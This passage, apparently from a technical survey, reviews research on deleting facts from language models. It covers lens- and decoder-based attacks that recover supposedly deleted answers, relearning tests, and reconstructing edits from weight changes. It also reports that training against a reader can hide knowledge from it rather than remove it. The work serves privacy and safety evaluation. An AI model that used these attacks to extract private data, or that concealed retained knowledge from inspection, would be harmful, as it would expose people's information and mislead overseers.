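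Hakimi and colleagues were also promoting a rival to REVS. On OLMo-7B, less text could be recovered after their method than after REVS (24.5%), but REVS did better on the three other models, even though they had not tuned it for each one.

Their results also show the limits of hiding only part of a string. When they edited the single position where their method predicted the most effect, the 21 outputs reproduced 5% of passages exactly but 50% closely. One wrong token makes an email address useless, but a paragraph from a medical record with one wrong token would still reveal most of its contents.

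The choice of token also matters. Deleting the rarest tokens worked best in the REVS experiments on emails, but when Hakimi and colleagues compared single positions, choosing the rarest token worked worst and left 81% of passages recoverable. Their method changes some tokens' scores much more easily than others, so it may not be able to suppress a rare token.

### Hundreds or thousands of deletions

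Hakimi and colleagues also accumulated 100 deletions in the same model. With REVS, the share of passages blocked under ordinary decoding rose from 83% after 10 deletions to 89% after 100, so later edits did not bring earlier passages back. Sampling still recovered 26% of passages. Their own method left only 3.7% recoverable, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text from 16.6 by an average of 53. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. A low recovery rate after many edits may therefore mean that the model has become worse at producing any text.

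Closed-form editors have handled larger sets. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, deleted about 866 email addresses, phone numbers and URLs from GPT-J. Their method, PME, finds a final hidden state that makes the model output a placeholder, such as a dummy address. It then divides the change among all layers according to how much each contributed to the original output, and applies MEMIT's batch formula. Across prompts of three lengths, leaks fell from 2,655 to 5 with PME and to 20 with MEMIT, though other tables in the paper imply a starting total of 2,179. Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues, in *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing*, used PME on a smaller Italian and English model. Leaks from 380 prompts fell from 341 to between 12 and 16.

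Both studies checked only the text that the models generated, so the hidden states may still contain much more. Training a model to write a placeholder is a form of Empty Response. In the 2023 study, most single answers remained readable after MEMIT edits with that objective.

MEMIT doesn't always suppress facts even at the output when it deletes many at once. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted 1,000 CounterFact facts at once from Llama-3.2-3B. The original answers had an average probability of 22.1% before the edit, 13.8% after MEMIT and 1.4% after AlphaEdit. Their method, which also trains the new MLP outputs to be orthogonal to the old ones, reduced this probability to zero.

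Lin and colleagues also plotted MLP outputs from layer 16 in two dimensions. The points for MEMIT and AlphaEdit largely overlapped those of the unedited model, while the points for ZeroUnlearn formed a separate cluster. They take the separation as confirmation that the information is gone, but adding the same vector to every point would also produce a separate cluster while preserving all the differences between the facts. The overlap also doesn't prove that anyone could read the answers from these outputs.

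No one appears to have published a measurement of how many answers an attacker could read from hidden states after a closed-form edit deletes hundreds or thousands of facts. The closest results are the tests on 50 emails above and the mask that reversed many edits from batches of 1,000, though those edits had replaced answers instead of deleting them.

It is hard to predict whether larger batches would make deleted facts easier or harder to recover. As a batch grows, MEMIT has to fit more facts with the same few matrices, so each edit may fall further short of its target and leave more of the answer readable. But accumulated damage could also scramble the hidden states so that the lens no longer shows the answer. One could separate these effects by running the same attack on a few hundred facts after deleting them individually and then as part of batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Running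 the attack on facts that were not deleted would provide a control. If recovery fell for those as well, the edit would have damaged the readings in general.

### Facts about images

The 2025 study by Patil and colleagues extends the original attacks to LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 samples, each with an image, a question and a one-token answer. Each sample also includes reworded questions and altered images for attacks, and related questions and images for measuring damage. They deleted one answer at a time with a rank-one LoRA update to an MLP matrix in layer 7. ROME's update is also rank-one, but they set the weights by gradient descent instead of a closed-form step.

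The attacks again include Head Projection and Probability Delta. A new variant measures how the changes between layers themselves change, but it did no better than Probability Delta. Another attack fine-tunes the edited model on unrelated data before running Head Projection. The strongest black-box attack both rewords the question and replaces the image. The table gives percentage success rates at $B=20$ for the 7-billion-parameter model.

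| Deletion objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Head Projection after fine-tuning | Reworded question and new image | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 77.7 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 | 96.5 |
| Error Injection | 42.3 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 48.5 | 89.5 |
| Fact Erasure | 30.0 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 45.5 | 95.6 |
| Input Rephrasing defence | 15.9 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 97.4 |
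| Max-Entropy defence | 18.5 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 43.1 | 88.3 |
| Head Projection defence | 3.6 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 15.7 | 99.9 |

Head Projection is the most effective defence for facts about images, whereas Max-Entropy worked best on GPT-J in 2023. It also lowers the black-box attack's success from 45.5% under Fact Erasure to 15.7%, which neither lens defence managed for text. It changes accuracy on related images by only 0.7 points, compared with 12 for Max-Entropy. As before, it remains vulnerable to the Probability Delta attack, which recovers 13.3% of the answers.

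Patil and colleagues suggest that Empty Response, Error Injection and Fact Erasure may lower the answer's probability so far that the answer becomes easier to detect. This could help Probability Delta, which also detects sharp falls in probability. But a large drop can't explain the 77.7% for Head Projection after Empty Response, because those answers must have been near the top of the list.

One sample question about an image asks what kind of habitat a photo shows, and the answer is "forest". A model can recognise trees without having stored any fact about that photo, so deleting the answer partly means stopping the model from describing the scene. The study has no baseline for how often the attacks would succeed on a model that could use only the picture.

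The location of the edit also matters. Patil and colleagues tried the Head Projection defence on the projector, which converts image features into inputs for the language model. The lens attack recovered 20.5% of the answers, and the combined rewording attack recovered 57.3%. Changing the projector's weights may hide less because they come before the layers that store most factual knowledge.

The larger model seemed to resist attacks better. After Fact Erasure, both the Head Projection attack and the combined rewording attack recovered fewer answers from the 13-billion-parameter model than from the 7-billion-parameter model. Patil and colleagues suggest that deletion could be more robust in larger models, but a comparison of two sizes with one objective is weak evidence, and the edits were in different layers (9 and 7).

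Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised recovery under every objective. With the Head Projection defence, recovery rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, although another table in the same paper gives 5.2% for what appears to be the same test. The extra data contained none of the deleted answers, so the edited model must still have held the information the attack recovered.

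## Checking a clean result with stronger readers and relearning

If a little fine-tuning brings deleted answers back, an attack that found nothing in the hidden states may have missed answers that were still there. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B to shift its hidden states at layer 7 towards a fixed random vector whenever a text dealt with hazardous biology or cybersecurity. Accuracy on 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions fell from 63.9% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The logit lens also scored 26.8% at the last layer and did similarly poorly at the others. They then fine-tuned the model on five of the biology texts it was meant to forget, and accuracy rose to 59.0%.

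Five texts cannot contain the answers to most of those questions, and five texts about cybersecurity raised biology accuracy almost as much, to 58.1%. So the knowledge must still have been in the model, in a form that the lens could not detect. Unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore it, and some other target vectors were much more resistant to relearning from five texts than the random one.

Researchers call this kind of test "relearning." It can expose knowledge that a lens misses, but it also trains the model, so part of any recovery may be new learning. A better reader of hidden states would avoid that problem.

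### Lenses that translate between layers

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with the change of coordinates between layers by adding a translation for each one:

$$\hat h = h + A_\ell h + b_\ell$$

The unembedding matrix then decodes $\hat h$ instead of $h$. Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. In the version *LatentLens* (2026) describes, $A_\ell$ starts at zero.

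The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a drawback for a deletion test because that output is the one place where the edit has certainly worked. If later layers reliably turn "Seattle" into "dummy", a tuned lens could learn to make the same correction and hide the leak. The risk is small for a single edited fact, which ordinary training text rarely mentions, but larger when a developer has removed a whole topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does.

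The tuned lens does not always decode more than the logit lens. On image tokens, *LatentLens* reports a gain of 1.8 percentage points for one pair of models and losses for the other three pairs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested both lenses on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its hidden states. In the best case, the tuned lens raised the share of decoded tokens that matched the correct output from 3.4% to 5.3%. A vector can therefore strongly affect the output even when neither lens can decode it.

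Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. It replaces the trained translation with an average derivative. With hidden states written as before, the definition in *Measure, Don't Optimize* is

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; i\le j}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell')}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}, \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\gamma_f\!\left(J_\ell\,h_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

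Here $\ell'$ is a later target layer and $\gamma_f$ is the model's final normalisation. Each entry of the derivative measures how much one number in the later hidden state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The average runs over ordinary texts, positions $i$, and positions $j$ at or after $i$. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ therefore estimates how the following layers would usually transform it. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

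This lens is not trained to match the final output, and averaging over ordinary text should remove a correction that applies to only one prompt. But the lens replaces many nonlinear layers with a single matrix, so it can still miss information that those layers treat differently from one prompt to another.

### Why a clean output does not imply a clean hidden state

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, state a theorem about what an output can hide. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $R$ the last hidden state, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the token that the model outputs. They choose a direction $v$ and split the hidden state into parts:

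$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

The vector $r_0$ is the average state, $\mu_S$ is how far the content moves the state along $v$ on average, $\zeta$ is random noise along $v$ with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. Now suppose that moving one unit along $v$ adds the same constant to every logit, give or take $\varepsilon$. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so a small $\varepsilon$ means that movement along $v$ hardly affects the output. The theorem then gives two bounds:

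$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information one variable carries about another, and the entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The hidden state carries information about the content if the content moves it by more than the noise does, but the output carries almost none if it barely responds to that movement. Because the spread depends on the layers that compute the hidden state and $\varepsilon$ depends on the unembedding matrix, output leakage can be zero while the hidden state keeps any amount of information.

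This proves that such a model can exist, but not that any unlearning method produces one. The bounds also suit simple facts poorly. If $S$ is one of a fixed list of answers, $\mu_S$ is discrete and its entropy power is zero, so the lower bound guarantees nothing. The upper bound measures how much the output adds about $S$ once the prompt is known. A prompt about the Space Needle has only one correct answer, so this quantity is zero even for an unedited model that answers "Seattle".

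The idea behind the theorem does not depend on these bounds. Content along $v$ has no effect on the output, but decoding the state with a different matrix can still reveal it. The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding matrix at every layer, so the lens and any loss built on it have nearly the same blind spots as the output.

### A decoder trained at each layer

To look for information in those blind spots, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder started as a copy of the output decoder. They trained each one on 80% of the facts the model was meant to forget and tested it on the other 20%. For TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, that was about 320 training questions and 80 test questions. The training loss counted only the answer tokens, and training stopped once the decoder no longer improved. The decoder then generated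 a complete answer from the hidden states at its layer, whereas earlier tests on unlearned models mostly used a linear classifier to choose among a few options.

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B models on TOFU after three unlearning methods: NPO, SimNPO and RMU. Almost all of the models revealed more through the decoders than in their own output. Results were similar for Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles. When prompted with the start of an article, the unlearned models copied almost none of the rest, but decoders at several layers reproduced a significant amount. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, while decoders at layer 28 recovered the correct answer, 2005, from all three.

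The researchers rewrote the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to require written answers. Three methods scored nearly zero at the output of Zephyr-7B, yet the decoders again recovered substantial content. RMU had looked most effective on the original multiple-choice questions, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked more than either under the trained decoders. Scrambling the hidden states may defeat a simple classifier without removing information that a stronger decoder can use.

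### Whether a trained decoder reads knowledge or learns it

These decoders can easily memorise their training answers. For Llama-2-7B, the matrix has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, while the MUSE-News question set has only 100 questions. Testing on other questions rules out memorisation, but the decoder may still guess answers from related facts it saw in training. TOFU, for example, has 20 questions about each author, and the training questions may reveal an author's country and genre, which could help the decoder guess answers in the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not say that they kept each author's questions together when they split the set.

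Their comparison also sets a trained decoder against an output that had no such training. It lacks a control in which the same decoder is trained on a model that never learned the facts. If the decoder scored 30% on that model and 35% on the unlearned model, only the extra five points would be evidence of surviving knowledge. An exact year is harder to guess than a genre, so the O'Grady example is more convincing than a high average, but it is a single case.

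Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a decoder by letting the original model do the reading. They copy the unlearned model's hidden state at one layer into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They repeat this with a model trained without the facts (the retain-only model), which shows how far it should fall if nothing remains. The ratio of the two falls measures erasure at that layer:

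$$\text{erasure}_\ell = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{retain-only}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

If the log-probability falls by 0.5 with the unlearned model's state at a layer and by 2.0 with the retain-only model's state, erasure at that layer is 25%. The Unlearning Depth Score is the average erasure across layers, weighted by the retain-only fall and excluding layers where that fall is 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the model matches the retain-only model.

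Lee and colleagues compared the Unlearning Depth Score with 19 other measures. They checked how well each separated 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not, and how stable it remained when they compressed or fine-tuned unlearned models. The Unlearning Depth Score came first, with an overall score of 0.951. The logit lens came second with 0.902, ahead of every measure that used only outputs. Their version of the logit lens compares each reading with the retain-only model's, a control that a single reading lacks. The logit lens is evidently still useful for comparing models, even though a clean reading of one model can be wrong.

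### J-Access and the return of forgotten facts

*Measure, Don't Optimize* uses the Jacobian lens to test whether readings taken before relearning predict how much will return. Its score, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. The lens reads a band of middle and late layers, and a question counts as accessible if any piece of the name is among the top ten tokens at any of those layers. The score excludes questions the model answers openly, because ordinary output tests already cover them.

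The score then places the access rate $A$ between two reference models, both tested on the same questions:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

For example, rates of 60% for the original model, 20% for the retain-only model and 48% for the unlearned model would give a score of 0.7, using the rescaling between floor and ceiling described earlier.

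The researchers scored 398 public TOFU models covering eight unlearning methods. The access rate was higher than the retain-only model's for 85% of them, and the difference was statistically significant for 73% of them. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap. NPO did best by far, with a median score of 0. Only 46% of its models lay above the retain-only level, and about half would do so by chance if removal were complete. All the models trained to answer "I don't know" by ordinary fine-tuning lay above that level, with a median score of 1.00.

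Several checks suggest that these readings reflect the forgotten authors rather than an artifact of the lens. The signal was absent for similar authors the model had never seen, and it changed little when the researchers refitted the lens after unlearning. Models with higher J-Access also tended to have a lower Unlearning Depth Score (rank correlation −0.72).

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each sampled model on questions about some forgotten authors and tested it on questions about others. They fine-tuned the retain-only model in the same way and subtracted its gains from those of each sampled model. This distinguishes returning knowledge from new learning much better than testing on the facts used for fine-tuning.

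Models with higher J-Access recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.35 across all models and 0.45 within each method. They also recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70). A version of the score that also covers words from the answers reached 0.71 within methods. But the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the standard output test for forgetting, which are the ones a developer would most want to check another way.

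The J-Access score did not help predict which individual facts would return. The planned version ranked a fact that later returned above one that did not 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The answer's probability before the attack did slightly better, at 58.2%. A developer could use J-Access to choose between two unlearned models, but not to assure a particular person that their address will stay deleted.

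The study suggests that gradient-based unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share. Fine-tuning on a few authors reopens the route, and the fine-tuning mostly determines which other facts come back. This would also explain why fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on five cybersecurity texts restored its knowledge of biology.

### Training a model against its reader

Once a reader finds hidden knowledge, an obvious next step is to train the model until the reader finds nothing. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). During unlearning, they fit decoders to four layers and train the model to make even the best decoders fail:

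$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\!\left(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\right)$$

The first loss uses NPO to suppress the unwanted answers at the output, and the second preserves other knowledge. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the total loss of the decoders at the chosen layers $L_p$, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the decoders that best read the current model $\theta$. The minus sign lowers the model's training loss when those decoders do badly. The method needs about two extra hours of training and 15 to 50% more GPU memory.

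In the table, lower numbers mean less leakage. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Test | Original model | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | – | 13.0 |
| TOFU answers after relearning | – | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| TOFU, worst leak in 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | – | 73.7 |
| MUSE-News, copied text | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News, copied text after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
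| MUSE-News answers | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News answers after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE-News, worst leak in 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |

The clearest gain is in copied news text after relearning, where PARS scores 26.8 compared with 41.3 for SAM. That is a 35% reduction, although the figure in the paper's text is 61%. For answers about the news, the reduction is 10% in the table and 19% in the text. The text also describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but the score in the table is still 13.0. With 64 samples per question, most of the original leakage remains on both benchmarks.

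An attacker might also find out what PARS removed by testing how familiar a text is to the model. On such a test, PARS scored −104.6, while the other TOFU models scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The paper treats lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to score so low.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* tried a similar idea with J-Access and got the opposite result. The researchers added a penalty on the Jacobian-lens readings to an unlearning objective and averaged the results over three training runs at each penalty strength. The table also shows models from other methods with high or low Unlearning Depth Scores. The last column shows the share of held-out facts that returned after relearning.

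| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep erasure | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow erasure | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

Among models not trained to lower J-Access, those with low scores recovered few facts. When training penalised J-Access, the score fell, but the Unlearning Depth Score hardly changed and the model recovered more facts. The researchers conclude that the training hid the knowledge from the lens. This evidence comes from few runs and a modest fall in J-Access, from 0.67 to 0.55, so it points to a risk but doesn't establish a general rule. General performance also dropped slightly, and if the training made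 the model more fragile, that alone might have changed its recovery.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | PARS | Penalty on J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| Reader used in training | decoders optimised to find the content | Jacobian lens, an average derivative |
| Data for relearning | facts from the forget set | facts about some forgotten authors |
| Facts tested afterwards | the forget set itself | other forgotten authors |
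| Relearning compared with a retain-only model | no | yes |
| Erasure checked by patching | no | yes |

The choice of reader may matter most. The Jacobian lens can miss information that a model moves into a direction the lens does not decode. With PARS, the next round of decoders can find the information in its new place. But PARS uses only one simple type of decoder at four layers, so it could miss information too.

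The difference in testing also matters. PARS's relearning scores include facts used for fine-tuning, so its advantage on MUSE-News could partly mean that the model relearns those texts more slowly. On TOFU, the one benchmark that both studies used, PARS scores exactly the same as plain NPO after relearning. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to from their summaries. The fairest comparison would test both methods on held-out authors, with a retain-only control and the Unlearning Depth Score.

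### The 2023 defences and closed-form edits

The Head Projection and Max-Entropy defences are closer to the penalty on J-Access than to PARS, because both train against a fixed reader, the logit lens. The two white-box attacks in the 2023 study test the result with the same reader, so the 2.4% recovery rate for Max-Entropy could come from hiding answers as well as from deleting them. Two earlier results suggest hiding. The rephrasing attack, which does not use the lens, recovered about as many answers after Max-Entropy as after Empty Response. In the image study, fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back some answers that the Head Projection defence had hidden.

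It is unknown whether the J-Access result applies to these defences, because the studies of trained decoders, PARS and J-Access tested gradient-based unlearning, not ROME or MEMIT. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that after unlearning, a model's hidden states stayed almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only in the last third, whereas ROME changes GPT-J from layer 6 onwards. ROME also alters one subject at a time, so there may be no shared mechanism for relearning to restore.

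The closest evidence on closed-form edits comes from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025). They inserted new facts with MEMIT and other editors, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA, a light method, reduced the edit success rate from 96.6% to 66.5%. On CounterFact, an edit fails when the original answer is again more probable than the new one, so these failures more closely resemble a deleted fact returning. With 1,000 edits to GPT2-XL, success fell from 93.4% to 78.4%. Edits to GPT-J lasted better, with success falling from 99.1% to 94.5% after 10,000 edits and a related kind of fine-tuning.

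Fine-tuning only the layers that MEMIT had not edited removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. This fits the view that other layers can override an edit, although the original answer may become more probable than the new one while both remain improbable. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that models lose facts inserted by ROME and MEMIT more easily than facts from their original training.

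Most of the stronger tests would need some changes to work on ROME edits. The Jacobian lens is the easiest to adopt. A ROME edit doesn't change the weights of the layers after the edited one, so a tester could probably fit the lens once on the original GPT-J and use it on every edited copy.

A decoder needs many deleted facts to train on, but a model edited with ROME has only one. A decoder trained on that single fact could learn to output "Seattle" regardless of the hidden state. A tester could instead delete hundreds of known facts, each in a separate copy of the model, then train one decoder on some of the copies and test it on the rest. A PARS-style deletion objective has the same problem with a single fact and would make more sense for a large MEMIT batch.

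Patching is harder to adapt. If a tester copies only the last position's state into the original model, later attention heads can retrieve the answer from the original model's intact states at the subject tokens. If they copy the states at every position above the edited layer, they just get the edited model's output, because the remaining layers are identical in both models. Patching the last position late in the network, after most extraction has finished, would give the original model less opportunity to supply the answer, but the tester would still need a control state from a model that lacks the fact.

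### Recovering the edit from the weight change

Even an edit that passed all these tests would still change the weights, and an attacker who has the model from before and after the edit can recover the edited subject from the difference, as described earlier. Sun and colleagues also measured how often the whole attack succeeds, from finding the subject and question to getting the original answer from the old model. After MEMIT had edited 100 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, they recovered 35% of the original answers with one guess at each question and 78% with 20 guesses. On zsRE, the figures were 28% and 62%. The attacker needs a list of candidate subjects and questions that includes the right ones, and an estimate of the key covariance, for which 100 text samples were enough.

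The Head Projection and Max-Entropy defences do not protect against the search for subjects. They change the value that an edit writes, but the trace comes from the subject's key, which stays the same. Max-Entropy might interfere with the search for the question, which relies on increased certainty, but its flat outputs could also reveal the question.

Sun and colleagues propose hiding the key by mixing in the keys of unrelated subjects while preserving the edit's effect on the real key. With 100 edits, a perfect attack would give the true subjects an average rank of 50.5 among the candidates. Their attack gave 50.8 against ordinary MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. With strong mixing, the average rank rose to 394, and 96% of the edits still worked. Even stronger mixing hid the subjects better but began to damage the edits, and with AlphaEdit the edit success rate dropped to 46%.
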